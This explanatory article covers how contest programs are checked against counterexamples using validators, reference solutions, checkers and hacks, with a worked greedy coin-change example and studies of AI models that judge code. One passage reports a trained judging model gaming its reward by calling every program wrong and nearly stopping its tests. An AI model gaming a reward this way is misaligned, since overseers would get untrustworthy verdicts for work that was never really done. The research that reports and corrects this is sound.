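# Verifying Counterexamples by Running Code: Where Automatic Checking Works and Where It Fails

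## Claims, counterexamples and programming contests

A counterexample is a single case that shows a general claim to be false, as the number 2 does for the claim that every prime number is odd. Mathematicians often look for counterexamples to a conjecture before trying to prove it, and programmers look for them whenever they test code. For some claims, a computer can check a proposed counterexample by running a program. The clearest cases come from programming contests, where competitors write short programs to solve problems, and a program that works on almost every input still counts as wrong. Researchers have recently used the contests' programs and checking systems to measure how well language models (AI systems that write text and code) find mistakes.

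### Claims and counterexamples

*Can Language Models Falsify?* (Sinha, Goel and colleagues, 2025) splits a claim into a set of conditions, H, and a proposition, P. The claim is that P(x) is true for every x for which H(x) is true. A counterexample is an x for which H(x) is true and P(x) is false. In the claim that all primes are odd, H(x) is "x is prime" and P(x) is "x is odd". The number 2 is a counterexample because it is prime but not odd. The number 4 is not odd either, but it is not a counterexample because it is not prime.

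A less obvious claim is that a cashier can pay any exact amount with the fewest coins by always handing over the largest coin that doesn't exceed what is still owed. The coins come in certain values, and the cashier has as many of each as needed. Computer scientists call this natural method a greedy algorithm, because each step takes as much as it can without looking ahead.

Here x is a list of coin values and an amount. H(x) requires the coin values to be different positive whole numbers, including 1, and the amount to be a positive whole number. The coin worth 1 guarantees that every amount can be paid. P(x) is the statement that no payment of the amount uses fewer coins than the greedy one.

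People who use American money have reason to believe this. Kozen and Zaks (1991) point out in *Optimal Bounds for the Change-Making Problem* that the greedy method always uses the fewest coins when the values are 1, 5, 10, 25, 50 and 100. They also give a system, with coins of 1, 3 and 4, where it sometimes uses more coins than necessary. Small amounts in this system are easy to work out by hand.

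| Amount | Greedy payment | Coins used | Fewest coins possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1+1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 4+1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 4+1+1 | 3 | 2 (3+3) |

To pay 6, the greedy method takes the 4 first. That leaves 2, which it can only pay with two 1s, so it uses three coins. Two 3s pay the same amount with two coins. This example meets the claim's conditions but lacks the property the claim asserts, so the claim is false. Other amounts also disprove it, but one is enough. We don't need to know that two coins is the minimum, because any payment with fewer than three coins would disprove the claim.

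A counterexample must satisfy the claim's conditions as well as violate its property. If the coin worth 1 is removed, the greedy method has only 3s and 4s to make 6. It takes the 4, cannot pay the remaining 2, and so finds no payment at all. This does not refute the claim, because the claim requires one coin to be a 1. It would refute a different claim, that the greedy method finds a payment whenever the coins can make the amount.

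### Refuting a claim and proving it

The amount 6 disproves the coin claim, no matter how many other amounts fit it. A defender can only make a narrower claim, such as that the greedy method is always best with American coins. Sinha and colleagues trace the general idea to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that concrete contrary evidence falsifies a scientific hypothesis.

Examples that support a general claim do not prove it. Someone who tried coins of 1, 3 and 4 on the amounts from 1 to 5 would succeed every time, even though the claim is false. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about software in *Notes on Structured Programming*, where he wrote that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

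Taken literally, the remark is too strong, because checking a claim on every allowed input can prove it. Dijkstra knew this, but pointed out that there can be too many inputs to try. His university had bought a machine with a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit whole numbers. There are 2^54 such multiplications, about 18 quadrillion, and at some tens of microseconds each, testing them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. A processor that checked a billion pairs a second would finish in about seven months, but it would need more than 10^22 years for the 64-bit numbers that computers now routinely multiply.

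When there are few possible inputs, it is sensible to try them all. Testers can also narrow a claim to the inputs they can try. The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* gives the example of a function that is right for any date within 10,000 years of today. That range contains about 7.3 million dates, which a computer can check quickly.

In mathematics, a proof can sometimes reduce infinitely many cases to a few that can be tested. For example, Kozen and Zaks proved that if the greedy method fails for some amount with a given set of coins, the smallest such amount is more than one above the third-smallest coin and less than the sum of the two largest coins.

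The upper limit comes from a short argument. Write greedy(x) for the number of coins the greedy method uses to pay x, and best(x) for the fewest possible. Let L be the largest coin, let x be at least as big as the two largest coins together, and suppose the greedy method is optimal for every amount below x. Pick any coin c from an optimal payment of x. If c is L itself, the greedy method starts with the same coin, and what remains is a smaller amount that it pays optimally. If c is some other coin, then x has room for both L and c, and

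greedy(x) = 1 + best(x − L) ≤ 2 + best(x − L − c) = 1 + greedy(x − c) = 1 + best(x − c) = best(x).

The first step holds because the greedy method starts with L and then pays the smaller remaining amount optimally. The inequality holds because handing over c first is one way to pay x − L, so an optimal payment uses no more coins than that. Next, the greedy method is also optimal on x − L − c, and it would start paying x − c with L, which still fits. The last equality holds because c belongs to an optimal payment of x. So the greedy method is optimal at x too, and x cannot be the smallest amount where it fails.

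For coins of 1, 3 and 4, the only amount between the limits of 5 and 7 is 6, so one test settles the question for every amount. For American coins the limits are 11 and 150, so 138 tests are enough. Testers can stop at 149 only because of the theorem. For most programs nobody has such a theorem, and testers stop when they run out of time or ideas.

### How programming contests work

A contest problem begins with a problem statement, which describes the task, the format of the input and output, and the input constraints: how large the numbers may be, how many there are, and any guarantees about them. If a contest used the coin problem, the task might be to find the smallest number of coins that add up to a given amount. The constraints might allow up to ten different coin values, always including 1, with neither the values nor the amount above 10,000. Even these small limits allow more than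 10^34 inputs.

A competitor sends in a program, called a submission, and the judges' system runs it on a set of hidden tests and returns a verdict. The competitor usually sees only a few sample inputs. At the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), the main contest for university teams, the verdicts for a program that compiles are accepted, wrong answer, time limit exceeded (it ran too long on at least one test) and runtime error (it crashed). The website Codeforces, which holds frequent contests open to anyone, also reports memory limit exceeded, which ICPC treats as a kind of crash. When a program fails in several ways, the verdict normally records the first failure the system found.

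In ICPC's *Judging Notes* (2025), the judges tell teams that "accepted" means the submission was correct. That is a sensible rule for awarding points, but strictly, "accepted" means that the submission passed every hidden test. Verhoeff, Furon and colleagues (2026) say in *Guidelines for Producing a Programming Contest Problem Set* that they want correct programs but judge by testing. They therefore ask problem authors for ordinary cases and boundary cases, such as the largest and smallest inputs that the statement permits.

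Codeforces has made a sport of the gap. During a round its system tries each submission only on a small set of preliminary tests, the pretests; the main set comes after the round ends. Codeforces' introduction to the format puts the usual number of pretests at two to ten, and warns that they typically leave out the largest inputs and the awkward corner cases. A competitor whose program has passed them may lock the problem, giving up the right to resubmit, and may then read rivals' programs for it and try to break them. An input submitted for this purpose is a hack. (The obvious word was "challenge", but it translates badly into Russian, and the rival site Topcoder already used it.)

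The formal rules, posted by the site's founder under the name MikeMirzayanov, let the hacker type the input by hand or send a generator, a program that prints it, which is useful when the input is thousands of lines long. If the input violates the constraints, the system tells the hacker and ignores the attempt. Otherwise, it runs the program under attack on the input. A successful hack earns 100 points and an unsuccessful one loses 50, so guessing at random is a poor strategy.

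Hacks expose faults that the official tests miss. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a collection of 1,046 submissions to another site, the Universal Online Judge, that had passed all the standard tests for their problems before other users' hacks exposed faults. Such faults are called covert errors. Codeforces later extended the hacking period. MikeMirzayanov announced that for a week after the contest, strong competitors may try to break any solution, and that each input that breaks one is added to the tests that future submissions must pass.

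All of this depends on three kinds of program that competitors never see. The first is a reference solution, which the judges take to be correct and use to work out the right results. Software testers call any source of right results a test oracle, and a reference solution is the usual one in contests. Verhoeff and colleagues want several reference solutions per problem, written independently and in at least two families of programming language. The second is a validator, which decides whether an input satisfies the constraints. Competitors may assume that every input does, so the judges have to make sure of it. The third is a checker, which decides whether an output is acceptable. For the coin problem as set above, comparing two numbers is enough. If the statement asked for the coins themselves, the checker would have to accept different correct answers, since with coins of 1, 3 and 4 both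 3+3+3 and 4+4+1 pay 9 with three coins.

Organisers use different names for the checker. Kattis' *Problem Package Format* (2023), a specification for exchanging problems between judging systems, calls it an "output validator" and makes it optional, because a standard comparison suits most problems. The specification requires an input validator, a problem statement, at least one secret test and at least one solution that passes.

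Submitting a program therefore implies a claim of the form given earlier, where H(x) is "x satisfies the input constraints" and P(x) is "the program gives an acceptable output for x within the time and memory limits". The claim is false for a greedy program for the coin problem, and the input with denominations 1, 3 and 4 and amount 6 is a hack that breaks the program.

### Evidence that anyone can rerun

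Anyone who doubts the coin counterexample can check it without an expert by adding 3 and 3. A program of two hundred lines takes more arithmetic, but a machine can do it, and either side of a dispute can repeat the run. This makes contest programs attractive to people who evaluate language models. A model's explanation of a bug may be fluent and wrong, and somebody who knows the problem well would have to read it to find the error. If the model supplies an input instead, the evaluator can run the program on it.

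A bare verdict from a model takes even less effort and is much easier to fake. Deng and colleagues saw this while training a model to judge contest programs. In a trial run, they rewarded it only for the right verdict. Because 85% of the programs were faulty, it could earn most of the reward by calling every program wrong. The reward rose, but on a separate set of programs the verdicts stayed between 56% and 58% correct. The model also nearly stopped running tests, with its average number of tool calls per program falling from 4.9 to less than one. In the scheme they adopted, correctly calling a program wrong earned 0.05 points out of a possible 1, and providing an allowed input that broke the program earned 0.75. They could find no equivalent for correct programs, because no single input proves a program correct, so they had to reward "accepted" on the verdict alone.

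## How running programs confirms a counterexample

Sinha and colleagues turn the definition of a counterexample into a condition that a computer can test. Let A be the target program, whose correctness is in dispute, and A* the reference solution. An input x is a counterexample when

H(x) is true and A(x) ≠ A*(x),

where A(x) and A*(x) are the outputs of the two programs on x.

As before, H(x) means that x satisfies the input constraints. The claim is that the program gives an acceptable output for x, but a computer can't easily work out what is acceptable from a problem statement written in English. The second half of the condition therefore compares the program's output with A*(x) instead. This comparison is easy, and it gives the right result as long as A*(x) is the only correct output, so Sinha and colleagues left out problems with several right answers.

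Their formula covers only wrong answers. *Codehacks* (Hort and Moonen, 2025), a collection of hacks from Codeforces, uses a broader definition, in which a hack succeeds if the submission fails on the input, for example by printing something different from a fixed solution. Contests also count slowness as a failure, but Sinha and colleagues chose not to test for it. They used programs that had given wrong answers and let each one run for 30 seconds, although the contest limits for their problems averaged 2.4 seconds.

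### The check, step by step

The proposer, who may be a person or a language model, often submits a generator instead of the input itself. The whole check then fits in a few lines:

```
check(generator, target):
    x = output of the generator, run under a time limit
    if the generator crashed or ran too long:   return "no input"
    if the validator rejects x:                 return "input not allowed"

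    expected = output of the reference solution on x
    if the reference crashed or ran too long:   return "error: ask the judges"

    actual = output of the target on x, run under the problem's limits
    if the target crashed or exceeded a limit:  return "counterexample"
    if the checker rejects actual:              return "counterexample"
    return "not a counterexample"
```

The generator needs a time limit because it might never stop. Sinha and colleagues allowed one minute and told the models about the limit in advance. The validator then checks the generator's output and rejects any forbidden input.

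The reference solution runs next. If it crashes, there is no expected output, and somebody has to find out why. Codeforces reports a similar situation as "Unexpected verdict". A user called jackylova_fan_fan_fan got this verdict after trying to hack a rival's program with an input of 200,000 numbers. Another user explained that the input had broken a solution by one of the problem's authors or testers, which was supposed to pass.

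The target runs last, under the problem's time and memory limits. When the checker only compares two outputs, as in the coin problem, the last test in the pseudocode becomes A(x) ≠ A*(x).

Judges don't have to supply much code to confirm a counterexample. Deng and colleagues built *USACO Judge*, a set of problems from the 2026 USA Computing Olympiad (USACO) contests, with a validator and a reference solution for each problem. The longest validator has about 1,440 characters and the longest reference solution about 3,040.

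Deng and colleagues also recorded where attempts failed when they tested Arbiter, the model they had trained to judge contest programs, on the 1,046 programs with covert errors. For every 100 programs, Arbiter submitted a generator for about 76. About 75 of those generators ran properly, 71 printed an allowed input, and 50 of the inputs made the faulty program fail. So about five generators failed at the mechanical steps of running and printing an allowed input, while 21 printed an allowed input that the faulty program handled correctly.

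### The coin example

Suppose the contest version of the coin problem puts the number of coin values and the amount on the first line of the input, and the values themselves on the second. The target is the greedy program. Someone who wants to break it can submit this generator:

```
print("3 6")
print("1 3 4")
```

It runs instantly and prints two lines. The validator accepts the input after confirming that there are three different values, including 1, that all the numbers lie between 1 and 10,000, and that nothing follows the last value.

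The reference solution can't be greedy, so the judges use a dynamic program, which solves the small cases first and builds the larger ones from the stored results. Write fewest(a) for the smallest number of coins that pay the amount a. Then fewest(0) = 0, and for larger amounts

fewest(a) = 1 + the smallest value of fewest(a − c) among the coins c that are no larger than a.

This is correct because every payment has a last coin c, and the other coins must add up to a − c. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, the program calculates that the amounts from 1 to 5 need 1, 2, 1, 1 and 2 coins. For 6, a last coin of 1 leaves 5, which needs two coins; a last coin of 3 leaves 3, which needs one; and a last coin of 4 leaves 2, which needs two. The smallest of these is one, so the program adds the last coin and prints 2. The largest input in this contest takes about 100,000 such comparisons, which a computer finishes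 in a fraction of a second.

The greedy program takes 4, 1 and 1, and prints 3. Since 3 ≠ 2, the check returns "counterexample".

Small changes to the generator lead to different results. If it leaves out the coin worth 1, the validator rejects the input and the target never runs. If it sets the amount to 5 instead of 6, both programs print 2 and the check returns "not a counterexample", even though the greedy program is still faulty.

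### Why the proposer submits a program

An input as small as this one doesn't need a generator, but other inputs are too long to type. Deng and colleagues describe a program that had earned full marks on the official tests of a USACO problem about cows playing a version of rock, paper, scissors. The program sorted the cows into groups with identical strategies, then ran a loop c² times for a group of c cows. Arbiter found the loop and gave all 200,000 cows the same strategy, so the loop had to run 40 billion times and the program ran out of time. The input is 200,002 lines long, about 1.2 megabytes, but the generator that prints it has four lines.

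Depending on the set of problems, between 66% and 89% of Arbiter's allowed inputs were under a kilobyte, and between 7% and 24% were a megabyte or more. A language model would need hundreds of thousands of words to write out the large inputs character by character, and it would probably miscount. A generator can use the same number for the first line and for the loop that prints the rest, so the two agree.

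The proposer can also write code that searches for a counterexample, without knowing one in advance. For the coin problem, a generator could contain a copy of the greedy program and a slow method that tries every combination of coins. It could run both on the amounts 1, 2, 3 and so on, and print the first amount where their answers differ. With coins of 1, 3 and 4, it would print 6.

Sinha and colleagues tested a version of this idea. They asked models to write one program that prints random small inputs and another that solves the problem slowly but simply. They then ran the slow program and the target program on those inputs until the outputs differed. Their example is finding the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. The efficient algorithms for this take some thought, but a program that tries every set of links is easy to write. With 20 links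 there are about a million sets, which the program can check in a few seconds.

If a generator makes random choices and prints something different on each run, nobody can repeat the check. Deng and colleagues require generators to be deterministic, which means that they print the same input every time. A deterministic generator can still produce random-looking inputs. The generator that produced the "Unexpected verdict" chose most of its 200,000 numbers with a random number generator, but always started it from the value 233, so the sequence never changed. Judges can also save the printed input and reuse the file.

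### Why the reference solution stays hidden

The results of the random search show why the proposer's own idea of the right answer can't establish that an input is a counterexample. On average, 35% of all attempts ended with an input that was not a counterexample. In 86% of those cases, the target's answer was correct and the model's slow program was wrong, even though that program only had to be simple. In the rest, the input broke the constraints. As Deng and colleagues point out, an input on which two programs disagree doesn't show which program is wrong. The judges need a reference solution that the proposer didn't write and that they have better reason to trust.

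One reason to hide the judges' reference from the proposer is that seeing it can make the task too easy. Anyone who has both programs can feed them random inputs until the outputs differ, without understanding the fault. When Sinha and colleagues were choosing programs for their test, they had a language model write a generator of random inputs from the problem statement alone. They ran it for up to a minute per problem and compared the faulty program's outputs with those of the reference solution. The outputs differed for 58 of 403 programs, which they then removed.

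A second reason to hide the reference solution is that a proposer could search it for mistakes. An input on which the reference is wrong and the target is right would pass the check as if it were a real counterexample. Deng and colleagues also hide the validator and the checker, and don't tell the model whether its final counterexample worked.

Human hackers on Codeforces can't read the judges' solution, but they can compare a rival's program with their own solution to the problem. If their own solution is also wrong, the hack may fail.

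Hiding the reference solution also makes the test more like the situation Sinha and colleagues care about, in which a model has to find its own mistakes on a new problem without an answer to consult. But the check still needs a reference solution, so this method couldn't score an attempt at a problem that nobody has solved.

### Hacks on the Universal Online Judge

The Universal Online Judge (UOJ), a site popular with competitive programmers in China, lets users attack programs that have already passed every test. *Beyond Problem Solving* (Xu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. Users can read each other's submissions and send in an input if they suspect a fault. The system checks the input with the validator, runs the reference solution to get the expected output, then runs the target program and compares its output. If the target fails, the system adds the input to the problem's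 Extra Tests, which are kept separate from the standard tests, and rejudges every full-score program for that problem.

One hack can therefore lower the scores of many programs. If UOJ had the coin problem and its tests were too weak, every greedy program with full marks would lose them once one user submitted coins of 1, 3 and 4 with the amount 6. Users have made more than 2,000 successful hacks, and Xu and colleagues built the collection of covert errors from these.

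Judging all the programs again also provides some evidence about the reference solution. If the reference is wrong on the new input, correct programs will disagree with it, so a large share of the accepted programs will fail at once. Xu and colleagues report that the site's administrators step in when the reference solution breaks. If the reference passes and only a few programs fail, they consider the fault guaranteed to be real. This is good evidence but not a guarantee, because the reference solution and most of the accepted programs could share a mistake, and then the few that fail would be the correct ones.

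UOJ doesn't allow hacks on every problem. It usually excludes problems with purely random inputs and those where checking an input would take too much computing. These exceptions seem fairly rare. Xu and colleagues randomly sampled 500 programs that had failed the standard tests, and had to leave only 21 out of their hacking test because hacking wasn't enabled.

Other sites limit what a successful hack changes. On Codeforces, according to MikeMirzayanov, a program submitted during the contest keeps its verdict even if someone breaks it in the following week. Only programs submitted later for practice change to "hacked". At CSES, another programming problem site, an administrator reviews the input before it can join the tests. The site asks for small inputs that show why the code is wrong if the fault is in the logic, and for maximum-size inputs if the code is too slow.

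### What a positive result establishes

If the check returns "counterexample", the target program fails to produce an acceptable output within the limits on at least one allowed input. This refutes the claim that the program solves the problem. Arbiter refuted this claim for another USACO program that had received full marks. The task was to find a list of numbers that satisfied certain conditions on its smallest and largest values. The program used 0 internally to mean "no condition", but a condition could also include the value 0. Arbiter submitted a 14-byte input that asked for a list of one number whose minimum was 0, and the program wrongly answered that no such list existed.

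A positive result doesn't establish why the program fails, because a model can trigger a bug it has misunderstood. Arbiter also writes an explanation of each fault it suspects, and Deng and colleagues had three competitive programmers assess 400 of these. When Arbiter had submitted a counterexample and the target compiled, the counterexample worked for 71.6% of the correct explanations and 10.3% of those that were wrong or too vague to be useful.

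A positive result also depends on four assumptions. The validator must be sound, meaning it never accepts a forbidden input. The reference solution must be right on this input, though it may be wrong on others. The comparison must be fair to the target, and the programs must behave the same way when rerun. If an assumption fails, the check may report a false counterexample or miss a real one. The table gives an example of each from the coin problem.

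| What can fail | False counterexample | Missed counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Validator | It accepts coins of 3 and 4 without a 1. Nothing pays 5, so two correct programs may print different things. | It limits the amount to 1,000 instead of 10,000, and rejects the inputs that would break a program that can't handle amounts above 5,000. |
| Reference solution | The judges mistakenly use a greedy reference. It prints 3 for the amount 6, and a correct program that prints 2 seems to fail. | The same greedy reference prints 3 for the amount 6. So does the greedy target, and the outputs agree. |
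| Comparison | The problem asks for the coins themselves. The reference prints 3+3+3 for 9, and the checker rejects 4+4+1. | The checker only adds up the coins, and accepts 4+1+1 for 6. |
| Repeatable execution | The machine is busy with other work, and a correct program runs out of time. | A faulty program reads a piece of memory that it never set, and the value there happens to do no harm during the check. |

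Only the failures in the middle column can make a positive result wrong. Those in the last column let a faulty program go undetected, which is bad for the judges but doesn't cast doubt on the counterexamples they have confirmed. A validator that is too strict, for instance, can be a nuisance, but it never causes a correct program to be reported as faulty.

A counterexample that once made a program fail may not do so when the program is run again. UOJ has upgraded its machines over the years, and some programs that once ran out of time on a hack now finish. Xu and colleagues reran every hacked program and dropped those that passed. The counterexamples to those programs had been valid on the old machines, but the claim they refuted was partly about speed, which depends on the hardware. Xu and colleagues also left out problems that rely heavily on randomised algorithms.

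Researchers who run the check on their own computers have to imitate the original judge. Sinha and colleagues used a Windows machine and the same compiler settings as Codeforces. They compiled all the C++ programs under one recent version of the language, whatever version each programmer had chosen, and confirmed that this didn't change how the programs behaved. Deng and colleagues ran the accepted programs in their test set several times to check whether any passed on one run and failed on another.

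## Checking that the input is allowed

An input that breaks the constraints can't be a counterexample, because the claim doesn't cover it. The coin problem guarantees a coin worth 1. If the coins are instead worth 3 and 4, they can't make the amount 5, and one correct program may print −1, another may print a huge number used to represent infinity, and a third may crash. Computer scientists call a task with a guarantee like this a promise problem. Judges have to keep inputs that break the promise out of their tests, but even experienced authors make mistakes. I_love_Hoang_Yen, a Codeforces user who wrote a tutorial on validators, mentions a mistake of this kind at the 2007 ICPC World Finals.

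### Ranges, structure and costly promises

The easiest constraints to check concern the format of the input and the ranges of its numbers. Codeforces requires a validator for every problem and provides a library, testlib, for writing them. With testlib, the main part of a validator for the coin problem could look like this:

```
int n = inf.readInt(1, 10, "n");
inf.readSpace();
inf.readInt(1, 10000, "amount");
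inf.readEoln();
vector<int> coins = inf.readInts(n, 1, 10000, "coins");
inf.readEoln();
inf.readEof();

set<int> values(coins.begin(), coins.end());
ensuref(values.size() == n, "coin values must differ");
ensuref(values.count(1) == 1, "one coin must be worth 1");
```

Each of the first seven lines reads one expected piece of the input and stops with an error if something else is there. Even an extra space causes an error, which protects correct programs that rely on the exact format. The input with coins 3 and 4 and amount 5 passes every line except the last.

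Other constraints concern how the parts of the input fit together. In many problems, the input includes a network that must be a tree, meaning that its links connect all the points without forming a loop. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) includes a validator for such a problem. It reads n − 1 links between n points and tracks which points are already connected, starting with each point in its own group. Each link should merge two groups. A link within a single group would close a loop, so the validator rejects it. After n − 1 merges only one group remains, so the network is connected. The validator also tests separately for links from a point to itself, repeated links and disconnected points, but the loop test already covers these, so the extra tests only give clearer error messages. The validator caught two illegal tests, one of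 which broke a rule unrelated to the tree by containing a 0 where the smallest permitted value was 1.

Some promises take far more work to check, such as a guarantee that a network has a Hamiltonian path, a route that visits every point exactly once. In the worst case, all known general methods for finding one take time that grows exponentially with the number of points, so a validator may be unable to confirm the promise in a reasonable time for a network of a thousand points.

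The person who proposes the input can solve this by supplying a certificate, which is extra information that makes the check easy. Here the certificate is the path itself. The validator confirms that the list contains every point exactly once and that a link joins each point to the next, which takes a fraction of a second even for 100,000 points. The proposer doesn't need to search for the path either, because a generator can put the points in random order, link each to the next, and then add any number of other links. The judges must remove the certificate before they run the target program, since it isn't part of the input format and may reveal the answer.

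The coin problem could use certificates too. Suppose the problem no longer required a coin worth 1, only that the coins can make the amount. Coins of 3 and 4 with the amount 6 would then be a legal input, with 3+3 as the certificate. The greedy program would fail on this input. With the same coins, the amount 5 has no certificate because they can't make it. For amounts up to 10,000, the validator could compute whether the coins can make the amount without a certificate. If amounts and coin values went up to 10^18, it would be much easier to check a list of how many coins of each value to use.

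A bad certificate doesn't show that the input is illegal, because the proposer may have made a mistake. If the judges reject the input anyway, they may throw out a real counterexample. Certificates also don't work for every promise. If the promise is that a network has no Hamiltonian path, no known type of short certificate can prove it for every such network.

### How validators go wrong

Researchers who build large sets of problems usually have language models write the validators. In *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* (2026), a model receives only the problem statement and has to write a program that prints "YES" for legal inputs and "NO" for the rest. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) used the same idea in *CodeContests+* to replace the tests in CodeContests, a popular collection of contest problems. They ran each new validator on the sample inputs from the problem statement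 and sent it back to the model if it rejected any of them.

This test can only find validators that are too strict, because the samples are all legal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic way to detect when the model omits a constraint. The model can also include a constraint but check it incorrectly. The validator they print as a demonstration, about 200 lines long, is for a map-colouring problem in which no two countries may overlap. It tests whether a corner of one country lies strictly inside another and whether their borders cross. If two countries have identical borders, neither is true, so the validator accepts the map even though the countries overlap completely.

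Finding a validator that is too loose requires testing it on illegal inputs. Kattis lets problem authors store illegal inputs with each problem, and at least one of the problem's validators must reject each input. *AutoCode* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) had a model write 10 legal inputs and 30 illegal ones that a small change would make legal. The model then wrote three validators, and the one that classified the most inputs correctly was kept. With a strong model, this selection made little difference. Without it, the tests rejected 1.3% of correct programs instead of 1.2%, a difference within the margin of error.

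### CodeHacker's calibration phase

*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of testing into a repeated attack. In its system, a language model tries to break contest programs. The model first goes through a calibration phase, in which it attacks the validator and the checker that will judge its hacks.

The model writes a validator from the problem's constraints. It then reads the code and writes an illegal input that it expects the validator to accept and a legal but unusual one that it expects the validator to reject. For instance, if the problem statement allows n = 100 but the code requires n < 100, a legal input with n = 100 exposes the mistake. If either attack works, the model receives the inputs and rewrites the validator. The loop ends after a set number of failed attacks in a row.

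The model tests the checker in the same two ways, with an incorrect output that looks correct and a correct output that differs from the reference. In one problem, the output had to be a phone number split by hyphens into groups of two or three digits. The old checker deleted spaces before checking the groups, so it accepted outputs with spaces, which the problem didn't allow.

A model can misjudge which outputs are right, and a mistaken example would make a good checker worse. Shi and colleagues therefore limit these attacks to small inputs, require the model to derive the right output step by step, and have a second model review the result. They describe no such review for the validator. If the model misreads a constraint, it may write the same mistake into both the validator and the attacks, and the loop will end without detecting it.

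People provide the remaining protection. Experts wrote or repaired the validator or checker in fewer than 5% of cases, mostly for hard problems. Shi and colleagues give a guarantee that a Hamiltonian path exists as an example of a constraint the model can't handle. The 5% doesn't include all the human work. For the benchmark they built with CodeHacker, they also reviewed every validator and checker that the calibration phase had changed. Competitive programmers then inspected a random sample of 600 hacks and found them all legal. If the sample was representative, the share of illegal hacks is probably below about 0.5%.

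Mistakes of both kinds turned up in the CodeContests+ validators during the calibration phase. In a problem about computer memory, the statement allowed blocks of size 2^b with b from 0 to 29, but the validator required b to be at least 1, so no test could contain a block of size 1. In a problem about friends at a party, the statement allowed at most 100,000 pairs of friends, but the validator accepted nearly two million. A correct program written for the stated limit could run out of time on an input that large.

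### How many existing tests are legal

Shi and colleagues ran their improved validators on existing collections of tests for 2,000 problems. Only 71.41% of the tests in CodeContests were legal, compared with 81.84% in TACO, 97.32% in HardTests, and 99.66% in CodeContests+. Their own extension of CodeContests+ necessarily scored 100%, because they had used the same validators to filter it.

CodeContests did badly because it produced many of its tests by mutation, which means changing existing inputs. This is risky when the parts of an input depend on each other. If a mutation changes the coins 1, 3 and 4 to 2, 3 and 4, every number is still in range, but the input no longer meets the guarantee.

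Wang and colleagues had already checked all 1.18 million of these CodeContests tests with their own validators, and 67.1% passed. The two results are close given the different validators and problem selections. Both depend on how good the validators are, and neither shows which legal inputs are missing because a validator was too strict.

Tests with illegal inputs can make a problem useless. Wang and colleagues found more than 4,000 problems in CodeContests whose tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. They attribute this to illegal inputs and the lack of suitable checkers.

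### What each repair changed

Shi and colleagues also measured the effect of each improvement on 1,000 problems that need a special checker. They started with the CodeContests+ tests and added the improvements one at a time. They counted each program as correct or wrong according to its official verdict.

| Tests and tools | Wrong programs caught | Correct programs accepted |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | 82.18% | 95.34% |
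| With better validators | 82.08% | 95.50% |
| With better checkers as well | 84.04% | 96.62% |
| With CodeHacker's hacks as well | 96.05% | 96.38% |

The better validators made the tests catch slightly fewer wrong programs, because some of those programs had failed only on illegal inputs. Suppose the coin problem's only legal tests used American coins, and one illegal test used coins of 3 and 4 with the amount 5. The greedy program would pass the legal tests and might crash on the illegal one. If it did, the tests would correctly reject the program, but only because of an input it didn't need to handle. Without the illegal test, the program would pass.

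A program that passes a set of tests also passes any subset of it, so removing tests can never make the set catch more wrong programs or reject more correct ones. The direction of this change was therefore known in advance, and only its size was uncertain. The change was small because few of the CodeContests+ tests were illegal.

Better checkers improved both columns, which is possible because a bad checker can accept wrong outputs and reject right ones. The hacks then added 12 points to the share of wrong programs caught, a large improvement. The gain may be smaller for programs that CodeHacker never attacked, because it aimed its hacks at the programs missing from the first column, those that the official tests rejected and the older tests accepted.

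### Correct programs that start to fail

The hacks also lowered the acceptance rate for programs counted as correct, from 96.62% to 96.38%. Shi and colleagues see this as a correction, because the hacks exposed faults that the official tests had missed. When they compare collections of tests, they mark a lower acceptance rate as better. Wang and colleagues think a low rate mainly indicates bad tests, because a legal test shouldn't reject a correct program.

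Officially accepted programs can be wrong, as the successful hacks on UOJ show. The hacks had also passed the improved validators, so many of the programs behind the last drop, about one in 420, are plausibly faulty. But Shi and colleagues don't report inspecting those programs. Their experts confirmed that the sampled hacks were legal and broke their target programs, which the official judge had already rejected. An accepted program might fail the same hack because the checker or the reference solution is wrong, or because the researchers' machine is slower than the official one.

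The paper's table shows that a low acceptance rate can come from errors in the validators and checkers. Before the repairs, the tests rejected 4.66% of the correct programs. Better validators and checkers reduced this to 3.38%, a drop of more than a quarter. A lower acceptance rate therefore doesn't always mean better tests, since tests that rejected every program would have the lowest rate possible.

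The rate also depends heavily on how researchers run the programs. Zhou and colleagues found that the CodeContests+ tests rejected 31.6% of correct programs on 7,538 problems, while Shi and colleagues' figures for the same collection are all below 5%, even before the repairs. It is hard to believe that almost a third of officially accepted programs are faulty. Illegal tests can't explain much of the difference between the two studies, since removing them changed the rate by only 0.16 points in the table, and better checkers changed it by only about one more point. Shi and colleagues used only C++ programs and copied the Codeforces compiler settings, which may matter more.

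The correction is therefore still a reasonable guess about the last 0.24 points. To confirm it, someone would have to check by hand each input for the accepted programs that failed, and compare the outputs with several independent solutions.

### When the statement is ambiguous

A validator can only be right or wrong if the problem statement specifies which inputs are legal. Suppose the coin problem's statement said that the amount is "at most 10,000" and gave no lower limit. One author might write a validator that accepts 0, and another might require at least 1. A program that crashes on 0 is faulty under the first validator but may be correct under the second, and competitors never see which limit the author chose.

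Even careful authors leave such gaps. Verhoeff and colleagues illustrate their guidelines with a problem about a game in which a character flies between a floor and a ceiling. The problem statement guarantees that the x coordinates along each curve never decrease, but in their list of what the validator must check, Verhoeff and colleagues describe this as "increasing x values". A programmer who took that to mean strictly increasing would write a validator that rejects the problem's first sample, where the ceiling begins with a vertical drop. The list also omits several guarantees, including that neither curve crosses itself.

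During a contest, a team can ask the judges what an unclear statement means, although Verhoeff and colleagues prefer statements that need no questions. After an incident that affected a few participants, MikeMirzayanov added an automatic check to Polygon, Codeforces' system for preparing problems, that warns when the limits in the validator differ from those in the statement. The check works only when the limits are simple constants, and it can't catch a disagreement over whether "increasing" allows equal values.

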